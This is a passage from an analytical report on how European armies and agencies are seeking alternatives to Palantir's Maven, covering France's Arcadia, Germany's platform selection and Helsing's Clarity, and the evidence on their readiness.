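The interoperability clause helps explain why Palantir is hard to replace. An army that buys the same software as its allies can expect to exchange data with them more easily, so each new customer makes the software more attractive to the next. A European rival would start without this advantage, even if its software were just as good.

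Some British officials have called for a re-evaluation of the contract, according to The Star, but Richard Barrons, a retired general who once led the strategic command centre, told Bloomberg that it would be "crazy to exclude" Palantir. Much of the political pressure in Britain has been about the health service's separate £330 million contract for civilian work. A parliamentary committee wants that contract to end in 2027, but this would not automatically require the defence ministry to end its own.

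### The Netherlands

The Dutch have used Palantir since 2010, well before Maven existed. In June 2026 Derk Boswijk, the state secretary for defence, described this use to parliament as "very limited, compartmentalised, and small scale". Desmarais does not report which product the Dutch use, which units use it or what it costs.

Boswijk was answering Michelle Jagtenberg, a member of parliament who accused Palantir of having a "racist and anti-democratic ideology" and wanted the government to end the relationship. The House of Representatives had passed a motion in 2025 asking for more independence from the company. Boswijk said a "fully fledged alternative" must be available within two years, but did not promise to stop using Palantir immediately.

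Five months later, the target was still two years away. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post says the Dutch military was meeting potential suppliers in November and would probably need a combination of Dutch and other European companies. Boswijk told Reuters that Europe has plenty of knowledge of AI and decision-making but that "it's very fragmented". The target date is the middle or end of 2028, depending on which statement one counts from.

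This is the clearest commitment by any European defence ministry to replace Palantir software that it already uses. The Dutch case is also one of the easier ones, because small, compartmentalised use should mean few connections to other systems and less to rebuild. Even if the Netherlands meets its target, that will not show that NATO or Britain could stop using Palantir in two years. Maven will also remain in the Netherlands, at Brunssum, because the headquarters there belongs to NATO.

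### Ukraine

Ukraine has used Maven more heavily in combat than any other European country. According to Matlak, Palantir deployed command-and-control software in Ukraine after the full-scale invasion of 2022, and it works with a Ukrainian system to extend that system's capabilities. Matlak does not give the price or the terms.

Ukraine appears to use both Palantir and a home-grown system, in the most demanding conditions any European army has faced for decades. This matters for the European debate, which often treats the two as alternatives. Matlak is an outside observer, though, and does not explain what each system is used for. It would be useful to know which one Ukrainian commanders could more easily do without.

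### Denmark, Spain and Switzerland

Desmarais reports that Denmark signed a seven-year deal for Maven and Foundry and has recently said that it will look for local replacements. Denmark's armed forces probably use Maven too, since it is military software. But the evidence is limited, because Desmarais does not name the buyer and describes the purpose only as surveillance and data analytics.

The Spanish government signed a €16.5 million contract with Palantir in 2023. Desmarais does not name the buyer here either, and gives no product name that might identify it. Switzerland, which is outside NATO, has rejected Palantir's bids at least nine times because of security concerns.

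### The German and French armed forces

The German armed forces, the Bundeswehr, have ruled Palantir out for their new data platform. Thomas Daum, the head of Germany's military cyber defence, said it was "simply inconceivable at the moment" to let industry staff into the national database. Desmarais, citing Reuters, reports that the German military will not contract any American company for this work. These statements concern what the Bundeswehr intends to buy, not everything its units have used in the past, and German officers in NATO headquarters do work with Maven.

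France's position is less explicit. Bloomberg's account of Palantir's French business names the domestic intelligence service, Airbus and the carmaker Stellantis as customers, but no part of the armed forces. In June 2026 General Patrick Justel, the deputy chief of the French army staff, said the question was whether to "adopt Maven blindly" or look for other solutions. He would probably not have put it that way if the army already relied on Maven. These accounts suggest but do not prove that the French forces have no large Palantir system of their own.

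If so, the two governments looking for an alternative have less to replace than Britain or NATO, and can avoid moving years of data and retraining thousands of users. But they also have less experience running such software at scale, apart from what their officers learn in NATO posts.

### Intelligence agencies and police

The French and German decisions that attracted the most attention came from domestic intelligence agencies. Palantir began working in France for the DGSI, the domestic intelligence service, after the Paris attacks of November 2015. In June 2026 Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced on Instagram that ChapsVision would replace Palantir. Four days earlier, President Trump had restricted foreign access to Anthropic's leading AI models. "France must have its own tools," Lecornu said.

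The change will take much longer than the announcement implied. The DGSI signed a three-year extension with Palantir in December 2025, which should run until about the end of 2028. Pierre Lucotte, deputy head of Palantir France, told Bloomberg that the agency had told the company the next renewal would go to a French supplier. He complained that the government had "let everyone believe that the contract was ended on the spot". He has a commercial interest in playing down the loss, but the extension supports his account.

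ChapsVision is seven years old and has grown by buying 29 other companies. Its main product, ArgonOS, analyses information from different datasets, which an intelligence service needs to do to connect a name in one file to a telephone number in another. A Bloomberg analyst estimated that the DGSI contract alone would be worth at least $100 million. The contract would also be a substantial reference for ChapsVision in selling to other governments.

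The German press reported in May 2026 that the country's domestic intelligence agency, the BfV, had also chosen ChapsVision over Palantir. The agency declined to comment to Bloomberg, so the decision is less certain than the French one, which the prime minister announced in person.

The Bundeswehr has excluded Palantir from its own project, but the company still has government customers in Germany. According to Desmarais, police forces in Bavaria, Hesse and North Rhine-Westphalia use a limited version of Gotham to investigate serious threats such as terrorist attacks.

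## Arcadia, the French system

The French armed forces, which appear to have no large Palantir system to replace, have been testing a home-grown system called Arcadia. General Patrick Justel, the deputy chief of the army staff, calls it "our response to Maven", according to *Francia pondrá a prueba su propio sistema de mando*, a Defense News report from June 2026 republished by UNDEF, an Argentine defence university. That month the armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, told the French Senate that her ministry fully backed the project. She called it a sovereign alternative to Maven that would follow NATO standards and work with other systems, TNW reported. Her statement is good evidence of political support, but it describes what the system is supposed to become.

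The name Arcadia covers more than one product. Boursorama's *IA de défense* (2026) calls it a "digital ecosystem", while other accounts call it a platform or command software. Claims about it are hard to check because a "trial of Arcadia" can mean a trial of one component or of the whole system.

### What Arcadia is supposed to do

Arcadia's central task, like Maven's, is to use AI to combine battlefield data into a single operational picture. Public descriptions of how it does this are less detailed than those of Maven, and they come mostly from French generals who want the project to succeed.

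General Benoît Desmeulles, who commands the French 1st Army Corps, gave one of the earlier accounts of the system in April 2026, before officials were using the name Arcadia much in public. He called data the ammunition of the command post. Ruitenberg of Defense News reported that he promised a "true distributed working capability" centred on data and using advanced AI. This would presumably let officers in several command posts work on the same data and the same plan without being in one headquarters.

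Arcadia is also supposed to connect the battlefield picture to weapons. General Olivier Coquet, the head of the army's technical section, told reporters in June that France was working on a network linking sensors and weapon systems, similar to Ukraine's Delta system. Defense News' *France prepares Ukraine-inspired kill web for battlefield awareness* (2026) reports that the army will build the network first around Atlas, an artillery system from the French defence group Thales, and that it will form part of Arcadia. NATO's Maven team is pursuing much the same goal across the alliance.

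### Servers in the field

According to the French, Arcadia differs from Maven mainly in where it stores data. Justel describes Maven as centralised and Arcadia as "highly decentralized". Each Arcadia command post connects to servers deployed in the field, which are linked in a mesh so that data can take several routes. The army already has some of these data hubs and is buying more.

Justel gives two reasons for this design. If the enemy destroys one server or a link fails, the remaining command posts still have data and can carry on. He also says the design is easier to introduce, perhaps because the army can add one hub at a time.

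The first reason is sound, but the contrast with Maven is weaker than Justel implies. The Pentagon is also installing local computers so that forward units can keep working when they lose their connection. NATO's version of Maven may well be more centralised than the American one. Justel says the two differ in their databases and functions, and that NATO's has "certainly not the same performance", though he offered no measurements.

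Decentralisation also has drawbacks. Each command post that holds its own copy of the picture adds another copy to reconcile after a lost connection. Each post also needs enough computing power to run the AI on site, so a mesh of small servers may have to use smaller models than a large data centre could.

The other principle is an open architecture, in which products from different companies can connect to the system and exchange data through it. Justel wants to end the practice of giving one manufacturer the whole system, under which "everything is closed, they own all the data". In November the French procurement agency, the DGA, was rewriting its contract terms for the same purpose. La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026) reports that the agency wants to use its purchases to force suppliers to adopt open architectures, so that systems can take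 in AI from start-ups and from the ministry's own AI agency.

### Berthier, the army's language model

The army has also developed its own large language model for staff officers, called Berthier after Napoleon's chief of staff. Justel says officers use it to summarise information, retrieve operational data and help draft proposed courses of action, while commanders make the decisions.

It is unclear whether Berthier is a component of Arcadia or a separate tool that officers use alongside it. Justel presented Berthier as part of the army's wider work on AI for command. It is also unclear whether "its own" model means one trained from scratch or an existing one adapted to military documents. Adapting a model would be far cheaper and would probably serve staff officers just as well.

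These three uses carry different risks. An officer can check a summary against the original reports and a retrieved record against its database. A proposed course of action is harder to check, because it depends on judgements about the enemy and the terrain that no single document contains. Theatrum Belli's *Intelligence artificielle militaire* summarises a 53-page report by GICAT, the trade association for French land-defence companies. The report describes generative AI as useful for drafting summaries but warns that it can "hallucinate", so armies have to make sure its output is operationally valid.

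### The long history of Artemis

Justel says Arcadia builds on Artemis, an older defence ministry project that uses AI to process large amounts of data. Artemis has a poor record, and it is the best available evidence of how France handles this kind of software.

The DGA launched Artemis in 2017, according to *Can Europe Escape Palantir?*, a May 2026 article in the newsletter The Wald Brief that relies heavily on unnamed officers and officials. (The Defense News report dates the project to 2022, which may refer to a later phase.) The agency wanted a platform for French military intelligence comparable to Palantir's Gotham, which had impressed the French in Afghanistan. Athea, a joint venture between Thales and the French computing company Atos, took over the project in 2019.

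Progress was slow. In 2021 a French member of parliament called the project "unworkable and unsuitable", and by 2024 it had cost more than €120 million by several estimates. The ministry considered cancelling it, but technicians in military intelligence argued that they had no credible alternative. The head of military intelligence, Lieutenant General Jacques Langlade de Montgros, said the project had "a level of complexity beyond us". The project went back to the DGA, which kept Thales as the contractor but told it to speed up.

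In May 2026 a senior officer who had supervised the project told The Wald Brief that "today, Artemis works". An engineer responsible for digital strategy said France should have something resembling a real alternative to Maven by 2027, but conceded that Artemis could not yet designate targets. A defence-innovation official said only that France had "some layers", such as generative AI, tactical mapping and data fusion. The newsletter concluded that Artemis still looked more like infrastructure for bringing data together than an equivalent of Gotham or Maven.

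That would still be useful to Arcadia. Connecting old databases to a shared data model is slow, and any connections Artemis has already made could save Arcadia's developers years. But France built Artemis for intelligence analysts, who mostly study an adversary. Commanders also need data on their own units, supplies and orders, which an intelligence platform might not hold.

France has had trouble with command software too. In 2025 the armed forces ended SIA C2, a data-analysis project shared by the services and led by Thales and the French IT company Sopra Steria, after repeated technical failures. They then bought SitaWare, a command-and-control product from the Danish company Systematic that other armies had already used. The last time the forces had to choose between French sovereignty and working software, then, they chose working software, though still from a European supplier.

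### Who runs the programme and what it may cost

No single body is in charge of Arcadia. According to Justel, the army, the general staff and the Commissariat au numérique de défense (the ministry's digital service) have worked on alternatives to Maven. The DGA awards the contracts, and Amiad, the ministry's AI agency created in 2024, does related work. These bodies have different interests. For instance, the army wants something it can use soon, while the DGA must also consider fair competition and the health of French industry.

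La Lettre's *Les entreprises du Cercle de l'arbalète se positionnent sur les marchés* (2026) puts the market for the digital commissariat's contracts at €1.3 billion a year, for purchases of all kinds.

Arcadia could cost several billion euros, according to La Lettre's *Thales CEO Patrice Caine goes all-in to win billions* (2026). By comparison, Poland will pay roughly $300 million for five years of Maven, and Palantir's Pentagon contract had a ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion in 2025. These figures are not directly comparable, because Arcadia's budget may cover servers and networks as well as software, and a much longer period. But a country that builds its own system also has to pay to develop it, while Palantir can spread development costs over many customers.

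France hoped that the European Union would pay a small part of the cost, but La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) reports that the project did not get the funding because it was too French.

### The suppliers

Several lists of companies have appeared since April, and they differ partly because they answer different questions.

| Date in 2026 | Companies named | What the list describes |
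|---|---|---|
| April | Comand AI, ChapsVision, Safran's AI business, Mistral AI | French AI companies of note to defence |
| June | Mistral AI, Safran.AI, Thales, Airbus | Companies developing Arcadia with the armed forces, according to Justel |
| September | The same four | Suppliers of Arcadia's data and technology, according to internal German notes |
| October | Thales, Systematic, ChapsVision | Competitors for the coming contracts |

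Desmeulles declined to give specifics, so the April list is Ruitenberg's description of French industry rather than a list of suppliers. It does not show that Comand AI and ChapsVision were working on Arcadia in April and had lost their places by June. Justel may not have named every company, since he introduced his four with "including".

Nobody has published a division of labour between the four. What they do elsewhere gives some idea of what each could contribute.

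Mistral AI, which makes large language models, has a partnership with the ministry. *Un véritable changement de paradigme* (Thierry, 2026), an October interview with Alain Droniou, a technical deputy director at Amiad, lists uses of the partnership: drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and controlling Pendragon, an experimental robotic unit. Only the planning is close to what a headquarters would want from Arcadia. NATO's version of Maven also runs a Mistral model, so the company stands to gain whichever system Europe's armies choose.

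Safran.AI, part of the French aerospace group Safran, specialises in recognising objects in images and video. The GICAT report cites its ODIN products, which detect and identify objects in footage from surveillance drones. Project Maven began with this kind of work.

Thales has the widest range of relevant products. It is a partner in Athea, supplies Atlas, and makes ANTICIPE, an AI assistant for headquarters staff. According to the GICAT report, ten people using ANTICIPE in a NATO exercise in October 2023 rivalled the Brunssum headquarters, which had about a thousand. However, Thales had representatives in the group that wrote the report, and a claim this large needs an explanation of how the two teams' results were compared.

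Airbus's role is the least clear. The company markets software that gives soldiers a shared three-dimensional view of the battlefield on laptops or mobile devices and supports missions from planning to execution. In July Airbus (2026) described a strategic partnership with Comand AI, the start-up from the April list. Comand AI could therefore reach Arcadia through Airbus, though nothing public confirms that it has.

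By October the companies were competing for the main contracts. La Lettre reported that Thales had built a contender in five months and planned to bid on every layer of the system. Its rivals include ChapsVision, which the French domestic intelligence service has chosen to succeed Palantir, and Systematic, whose SitaWare the French forces already use. About ten manufacturers from several countries are on the shortlist.

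A win for Systematic would weaken the German objection that Arcadia would replace dependence on an American company with dependence on French ones. If Thales won every layer, that objection would be stronger, and Justel's hope of avoiding a single dominant manufacturer would look unrealistic. Open interfaces would still help, but they are much more valuable when another company's product is connected to them.

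### Three trials and no published results

French soldiers had used some form of Arcadia in at least two exercises before June 2026, including Dacian Fall in Romania. Justel mentioned that trial but did not give its date, purpose or outcome.

The other was Orion 26, a very large French exercise that ran from October 2025 to the end of April 2026, with live activity from early February. Ebbutt reports in *French Army tests new C2 approach during Exercise 'Orion 26'* that it aimed to prepare the forces for complex situations in hybrid and contested environments. In the scenario, a hostile country invaded a NATO member, and allied forces defended it and then counter-attacked. The exercise began with about four months of planning, in which staff had to design a campaign under time pressure.

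The main land part of Orion 26 tested new technology and concepts for commanding the 1st Army Corps and the 1st Division. Arcadia was presumably used there. One phase was a command-post exercise in which computers simulated the fighting. This is a reasonable way to test such software because the organisers know where every simulated unit is and can compare that with what the headquarters believed. Simulation reproduces faulty sensors and missing data less well.

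Neither trial produced a published result. The closest is a remark by Desmeulles in April, during Orion 26. He said his corps was seeing "very, very good" results from putting data at the centre of its work, but had a little way to go before he would consider it practically perfect. He was describing a way of working of which Arcadia is only a part, and he gave no figures for speed or accuracy.

France then took Arcadia to NATO's Coalition Warrior Interoperability Exercise (CWIX), held in Poland from 8 to 26 June 2026 (Rommen, *NATO drills*). CWIX tests whether different countries' systems can exchange data and use it. For example, a French system might send a unit's position to another country's system, and engineers would check that it arrives, that the unit appears in the right place and that the receiving software recognises the type of unit. Passing such a test matters a great deal because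 France wants its allies to accept Arcadia, but it would not show that Arcadia's AI had identified the unit correctly.

The standards are those of Federated Mission Networking (FMN), NATO's framework for joining national networks for an operation. Justel said that the French had designed Arcadia to comply with FMN and that Maven had not integrated FMN's requirements. Palantir replied that Maven was "compliant with the principles of FMN" and that the company was working with NATO towards official certification. Colonel David of NATO's Maven team said Maven was already integrated with more than ten NATO systems and that his team was focused on the final certification.

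Justel had a point, since software that complies with the principles of a standard can still fail to exchange a particular message. But designing a system to comply also doesn't certify it, and the French have not announced a certification for Arcadia. Maven also had working connections to NATO systems in June, which matter more in practice than a certificate. Neither France nor NATO appears to have published the results of Arcadia's tests at CWIX.

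France has been demonstrating Arcadia to NATO and plans to offer it to European partners. Justel said that a number of countries, which he did not name, were interested, and that they typically told the French they had gone with Maven because there was no choice. He also said that Britain is working on a similar system of its own and discussing how to connect it to Maven. A government can express interest in Arcadia without committing to it, and Poland, which hosted CWIX in June, signed its contract for Maven in November.

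### The timetable

French officials have given dates for Arcadia that are hard to reconcile. In April Desmeulles thought the system might be ready within months and could be used in exercises in September 2027. The ministry presented Arcadia to the press on 29 September 2026, and Lausson (2026) reported afterwards in *Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines* that it would not enter service before the end of 2027. In November, according to The Jerusalem Post, Alexandre Lahousse, the deputy head of the DGA, told Reuters that an operational version would be available for field deployment by mid-2027.

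These dates may refer to different stages. The army could receive a first usable version in mid-2027, try it in large exercises that September and declare it in service at the end of the year. No official has described this sequence, and it would still put the first usable version about a year later than Desmeulles suggested in April, unless he meant a prototype. Given the history of Artemis, the more cautious date is safer to plan around.

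Lahousse also said that Arcadia would have several suppliers and that the DGA planned to award at least some of the contracts by the end of 2026. No award had become public by early December. The software soldiers used in Romania, France and Poland must therefore have been a prototype that the companies and the army put together before the main competition ended. The software the DGA buys may be quite different, especially if a company outside Justel's original four wins a large share.

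Contracts signed in late December would leave about six months before the mid-2027 deadline. NATO took nearly 15 months after buying Maven to declare it fully operational, even though Maven was a finished product from one company. The French will have to make products from several companies work together on a network of field servers that the army is still buying. Six months could be enough for a limited version in a few command posts, particularly if the prototype already does most of what they need.

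## Germany's data-integration platform and its candidates

Germany so far has only a selection process, while France has a named system and a list of companies. The Bundeswehr wants software that automatically evaluates battlefield data and hopes to start using it in 2027, according to *Bundeswehr plant 2027 Einführung von Palantir-Alternative* (2026). The project has no settled public name. In April, Großwald's *Bundeswehr Will Not Use Palantir for Military Cloud and AI Project* called it a military cloud and AI project, whereas press reports in September described only the analysis software. These could be different purchases, since a military cloud is mainly storage and computing power, and the analysis software that runs on it could come from another company.

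Most of the public information comes from Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, who heads the Cyber and Information Domain Service, the branch responsible for the Bundeswehr's networks. Daum discussed the project with the business daily *Handelsblatt* in April and September 2026. His remarks, as news agencies relayed them, include target dates and a reason for excluding Palantir, but no budget, number of users or list of requirements. They also leave open whether the software will help commanders plan and give orders, or only collect and search data for them. This distinction is important for the selection because some candidates make software for searching databases and others make software for finding targets.

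### Why Daum ruled out Palantir

Asked about contracts for Palantir, Daum told *Handelsblatt*, "I don't see that happening at all at the moment," according to Reuters' *Germany's military shuns Palantir for now, cyber chief tells Handelsblatt* (2026). His reason was that letting industry staff into the national database was inconceivable for now, although the Bundeswehr was interested in what the software could do for its own database.

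The objection is more to Palantir's people than to its software. Palantir's engineers work alongside NATO's team on the alliance's version of Maven, and engineers who connect a database to such a system usually need to see at least some of the data. A buyer that won't give Palantir's engineers that access has to train its own.

Palantir disputes that it needs such access. It says customers can install and operate the software without Palantir staff on site, according to osna.fm's *German Military Rejects Palantir, Pivots to Domestic and European Tech*. In November the company added that it could not access a customer's data without instructions or lock the customer out of locally run copies, *Helsing stellt Palantir-Alternative vor* (2026) reports. If these claims are right, the Bundeswehr could in theory have run Maven itself. But it would have needed enough skilled staff to build and repair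 the connections, and no German official has said publicly whether it has that staff.

It is also unclear whom Daum's rule covers. The words Reuters quoted exclude "industry staff", which would cover employees of a Stuttgart company as well as an American one. Großwald reads the rule as excluding only the staff of foreign manufacturers. If it covers all industry staff, the winner of the German contract must deliver software that the Bundeswehr can connect and maintain without the supplier's help. Under Großwald's reading, a German company could send in its engineers, but a French one could not.

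Daum's "at the moment" leaves open a later role for Palantir, and Louis Mosley, one of the company's senior executives, still hopes to persuade Germany, according to InternetUA's summary of a November Reuters report. He mainly argues that Maven has proved itself in combat. Daum may have some sympathy with this argument. osna.fm reports that he acknowledged Palantir's software is superior, although in the quotation Reuters carried he expresses only interest in its functions.

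### Three names, thirty offers and a shortlist

*Handelsblatt* also reported that the Bundeswehr had shortlisted three competitors. According to osna.fm, they are Almato, a Stuttgart subsidiary of the German IT company Datagroup; Orcrist, a Berlin start-up; and ChapsVision, from Paris. The names are credible because *Handelsblatt* is an established newspaper with good access to Daum, but they come from its reporting, not from an official announcement.

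The field looked much larger by September, when Daum told the same newspaper that the Bundeswehr was evaluating 30 AI tools (The Straits Times, *German military evaluating 30 AI tools for introduction from 2027*, 2026). German companies made most of them, and ChapsVision was among the few foreign businesses. The exercise was a *Markterkundung*, a market survey that German public buyers use to learn what is on offer before they invite bids, so taking part doesn't bring a company much closer to a contract.

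It is odd for a buyer to go from three companies to thirty. The April list may have covered one part of the work, such as the database, and the September survey another, such as analysing battlefield data. Or the Bundeswehr may have had early favourites and then decided, or been advised, to look more widely. ChapsVision is the only company that the available reports name in both groups.

By mid-November Germany had a shortlist that did not include Palantir. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that none of the options could match Palantir's software, but that they would be good enough, covering about 80 per cent of German needs within a year. InternetUA's summary does not name the options, so it is unclear whether Almato and Orcrist are still candidates.

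No contract award from this shortlist had become public by early December, and Daum's timetable does not require one before the new year. He was "optimistic" about having a prototype in the second quarter of 2027 and expected full implementation in 2028. To have a prototype by then, the Bundeswehr would probably have to engage at least one supplier by early spring. "Deployment from 2027" therefore refers to a prototype, and most units are unlikely to receive the software until a year later. Daum has not specified whether the prototype will be a demonstration with sample data, a working installation in one headquarters, or something in between.

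The timing is awkward for the joint plan because France hopes to have an operational version of Arcadia by mid-2027, around the time of the German prototype. If the two governments spend a year examining a common "digital backbone", each may have committed to its own suppliers before they finish. They could still connect the two systems afterwards, but agreeing on the data model first would be cheaper.

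### Almato, Orcrist and ChapsVision

Little about Almato's or Orcrist's military work is public, and neither is known for running the battlefield picture of a large headquarters. Almato has a parent company that could lend it staff and money, but Orcrist is a start-up, and an army that depended on it would have to consider what happens if it fails or a foreign buyer acquires it. These risks are common with young suppliers, and the Bundeswehr could reduce them by insisting on open interfaces and a copy of the source code.

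ChapsVision is easier to assess because its customers are better known. An investigator using its ArgonOS software might have the contact list from a seized phone, a register of border crossings and a file of bank transfers. The same man may appear in all three, under two spellings of his name and one account number. Software of this kind has to recognize that the three records concern one person, link them, and let the investigator follow the links to other people.

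The Bundeswehr faces a similar matching problem with vehicles. But battlefield data becomes outdated within minutes, while a telephone number can stay useful for years, and lost connections are a greater concern in the field than in an intelligence agency's offices.

France's domestic intelligence service has decided to adopt ChapsVision's ArgonOS, and its German counterpart has reportedly chosen the company too. This is fairly good evidence that the product can satisfy demanding security officials, but weaker evidence that it can maintain a live picture of a battle. If the Bundeswehr mainly wants to search its own databases, ArgonOS may already be close to what it needs. If it wants a rival to Maven, ChapsVision would have to add a good deal or work with other companies.

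ChapsVision is also competing for the Arcadia contracts. If it won work in both countries, France and Germany would share a supplier, and perhaps some software, without agreeing on a joint programme. That outcome would also show how wary Germany is of French suppliers.

### How Helsing describes Clarity

The German product that has attracted the most attention comes from Helsing, a Munich defence company whose recent announcements have mostly been about drones and air defence. In *Clarity*, Linnemann (2026) presents the product's launch on 11 November 2026 as a return to the company's roots in AI. Helsing knows Palantir well because its technology chief, Robert Fink, helped build it.

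Almost everything public about how Clarity works comes from Helsing's own statement. According to *Helsing Clarity aims to ‘connect what is seen to what is struck’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the software takes in sensor feeds, open sources, written reports and data from the systems a unit already uses. It looks for military forces, facilities and positions in this material and presents its findings to a person for review. It then prepares the information a suitable weapon would need, and an operator has to approve each step from there.

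AI agents do the work in between, and Helsing says Clarity has hundreds of them. They share one ontology and one body of evidence. For example, one agent might find a vehicle in drone footage while another finds a vehicle mentioned in a patrol's report. Because both record their finds as the same type of object, with a time and a place, a third agent can compare the two entries without converting one into the other's format. A person reviewing the result should be able to go back to the footage and the report.

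This is much the same principle as Palantir's ontology, which is unsurprising given Fink's background. Fink stresses that Helsing designed Clarity for agents from the start, whereas Palantir added language models to an existing platform. Starting afresh probably makes the design tidier, but Helsing still has to do the slow work of connecting old databases. Because the agents share one ontology, they can also build on each other's mistakes. The number of agents is a poor measure of quality, since a company could divide the same work among ten programs or three hundred.

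Helsing says it trained the models on real operational data, on AI-generated synthetic data, and in simulated environments. Synthetic data can fill gaps where few real images exist, such as images of a rare vehicle in snow. How well this works depends on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones, and Helsing has published no accuracy figures that would show how well it worked for these models.

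Clarity runs on customer-owned infrastructure, so an army can keep its data on its own servers. Fink also lists access controls, traceability and rules for handling classified information among its features. This only partly meets Daum's objection, because someone still has to install updates and connect new systems. Palantir's customers can also run its software locally, so Helsing's stronger selling point is probably political. Bloomberg's *Helsing Unveils AI Military Software To Challenge Palantir* (2026) notes the company's emphasis on software built in Europe "under European control".

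News reports of the launch differ on what kind of product Clarity is. hartpunkt's *Helsing stellt neue Targeting-Software Clarity vor* (2026) calls it targeting software, for detecting targets and assigning them to weapons. The German news agency dpa described it as a platform for threat analysis and defence planning, and Helsing prefers "military intelligence". The functions in the company's statement fit the first description best, because they concern finding and attacking an opposing force. They do not include tracking one's own fuel, moving a brigade by road or issuing orders, which a headquarters also needs software for. On this evidence, Clarity overlaps with the best-known part of Maven but would not replace all of it.

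Helsing did not disclose whether any armed force was using Clarity or when it expected the software to enter service. A company with a paying military customer would normally want to say so, if the customer allowed it.

### The tests in Lithuania

German soldiers ran their first tests of Clarity within two weeks of its launch. The tests took place a few days before 22 November at the Rudninkai training ground, near Lithuania's border with Belarus, according to *German army starts testing kamikaze drones and AI targeting tool in Lithuania* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Neither the army nor Helsing appears to have published the results, and Reuters did not report how many soldiers took part or which data sources they connected.

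Helsing has offered to deliver an initial version within months to Panzerbrigade 45, the German brigade stationed in Lithuania, InternetUA reported. The brigade had about 1,800 of its planned 5,000 soldiers in the country in November and should be fully operational by the end of 2027. It is one of the German units most likely to be at the front in a war with Russia, so a working installation there would be worth more to Helsing than demonstrations in Berlin.

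The brigade would also be a good test of interoperability. In a war it would fight alongside allies and under NATO headquarters that use Maven, so Clarity would have to send its findings to Maven and receive data in return. Helsing says Clarity follows the relevant NATO standards, but such claims are hard to prove, as the argument between France and Palantir about certification has shown.

Helsing also makes weapons, and on 22 November the army tested exploding drones from Helsing and from Stark, another German company, at the same training ground. Clarity is supposed to work with weapons from any manufacturer, and a customer would want to check that it works as well with Stark's drones as with Helsing's. Reuters reported no link between the software tests and the drone tests, so the Lithuanian exercise does not yet show whether Clarity does.

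Lieutenant General Christian Freuding, the army chief, watched the drones and described both kinds of system as indispensable in modern warfare. His comment supports such systems in general, but not necessarily Clarity. In Reuters' mid-November report, he had asked how armies would protect their data, who would train the AI, and whether different platforms could work together. His opinion will carry more weight from February 2027, when he is due to become chief of defence, the Bundeswehr's most senior officer.

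### Whether Clarity is in the competition

It is not publicly known whether Clarity is a candidate for the Bundeswehr's platform. Helsing was not one of the three companies that *Handelsblatt* named. Clarity could have been among the 30 tools in the September survey, since most of those were German and the Bundeswehr might have seen it before the public did. The reports on the November shortlist discuss Helsing at length but do not place it on the list.

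The tests in Lithuania do not settle the question either, because the army was trying software with troops in the field, whereas Daum's cyber command is choosing a platform for the Bundeswehr. The two could end up with different products. For instance, the cyber command could buy a platform that stores and connects the data, and the army could run Clarity on top of it. Press reports that present Clarity as Germany's answer to Palantir omit this possibility.

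### Other software the Bundeswehr uses or is trying

Combining several products fits how the Bundeswehr now buys equipment. According to hartpunkt's *MOSA* (2026), it has for some months been applying a modular, open architecture to its armament projects, which should let it replace one part of a system without replacing the rest. Helsing says Clarity follows the same principles.

The Bundeswehr already uses SitaWare, the Danish command-and-control software that the French forces adopted after their own project failed. The new platform will presumably have to feed data into SitaWare or take over some of its functions, but Daum is not reported to have said which.

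hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr will ukrainisches Führungssystem DELTA testen* (2026) reported in November that Germany also wants to develop the Ukrainian battle management system Delta further with its Ukrainian partners and test it in the Bundeswehr. Delta has a combat record, which the European candidates mostly lack. But Ukraine built it for its own forces and war, and German units would need it to work with their radios, vehicles and security rules.

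Under a separate contract, Helsing gave the German procurement office the source code of a mission operating system for combat aircraft in early November, hartpunkt's *Combat Fighter System of Systems Nucleus* (2026) reported. This bears on Daum's concern about access, because an office that holds the source code can inspect the software and, if the contract and its own skills allow, change it without the supplier. Helsing has not publicly promised to hand over the source code of Clarity.

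The arms manufacturer Rheinmetall may be further along than its low profile in this debate suggests. It is working with Deutsche Telekom on Multi Threat Protection, a platform meant to combine satellite images with data from mobile networks, drones, radars and cameras in German data centres. The blog post *Ein Palantir mit deutscher Adresse* (2026), which relays a report in the business magazine *WirtschaftsWoche*, says that Telekom is to sell the platform to civilian customers such as airports and power companies from about the end of March 2027, while Rheinmetall concentrates on military customers. Rheinmetall's digital chief, Timo Haas, told the magazine that the company already runs a precursor for the Bundeswehr. Telekom confirmed only that the two companies were working together on drone defence. If Haas is right, the Bundeswehr has some experience with German data-fusion software,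 but his company is selling the product, and he did not describe what the precursor does or which units use it.

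## What a European replacement would have to do

Neither Paris nor Berlin appears to have published a specification for the software it wants, but buyers and commanders have said a good deal in public about what they need. The table lists six requirements that cover most of what they have said and compares them with the public evidence on Arcadia and the German products. "Unknown" means only that no published evidence settles the question. The German column covers the three companies that *Handelsblatt* named in April and Helsing's Clarity, which may not be in the competition.

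| Requirement | Who has asked for it | Maven | Arcadia | German candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combine very varied data | General Grynkewich, NATO's top commander | Yes | Claimed; number of sources unknown | Claimed for Clarity; unknown for the rest |
| Serve many headquarters at once | NATO, Poland, General Desmeulles | Yes | Tried in exercises; scale unknown | Unknown |
| Run on classified networks | NATO, Britain, Poland | Yes | Unknown | Unknown for military networks |
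| Keep working when connections fail | General Justel | Partly, in the American version; unknown for NATO's | Designed for it; results unpublished | Unknown |
| Exchange data with allies | Britain, Poland, Lieutenant General Freuding | Yes, though final certification was pending in June | Tested in June; results unpublished | Claimed for Clarity; unknown for the rest |
| Arrive soon | Germany, the Netherlands | In use | Between mid-2027 and the end of 2027 | Prototype by mid-2027, full use in 2028 |

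### Where the evidence is good and where it is missing

Maven's clearest lead is in the variety of data it combines. Industry sources told CSIS that the US Central Command version has added significantly to the 179 sources it had in 2024. NATO's version seems to be well behind, with 15 connected systems by June 2026, although one system can carry data from many sources. A European product would therefore have less to match if it only had to replace what NATO has today than if it had to equal the Pentagon's version.

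Serving many headquarters is hard mainly because many people change the picture at once. If a corps and one of its divisions both move the same symbol, the software has to keep one position and show both headquarters which one it kept. It also has to hide some data from some users. AFCEA reported that Colonel David, who runs NATO's Maven team, called Maven "the most advanced platform now within the alliance" for managing such permissions. Among European products, SitaWare probably has the best record. The Bundeswehr and some NATO bodies use it, according to InternetUA's summary of Reuters' November report, and The Wald Brief reports that the French forces bought it in 2025. An army using SitaWare would still need other products for much of the AI analysis.

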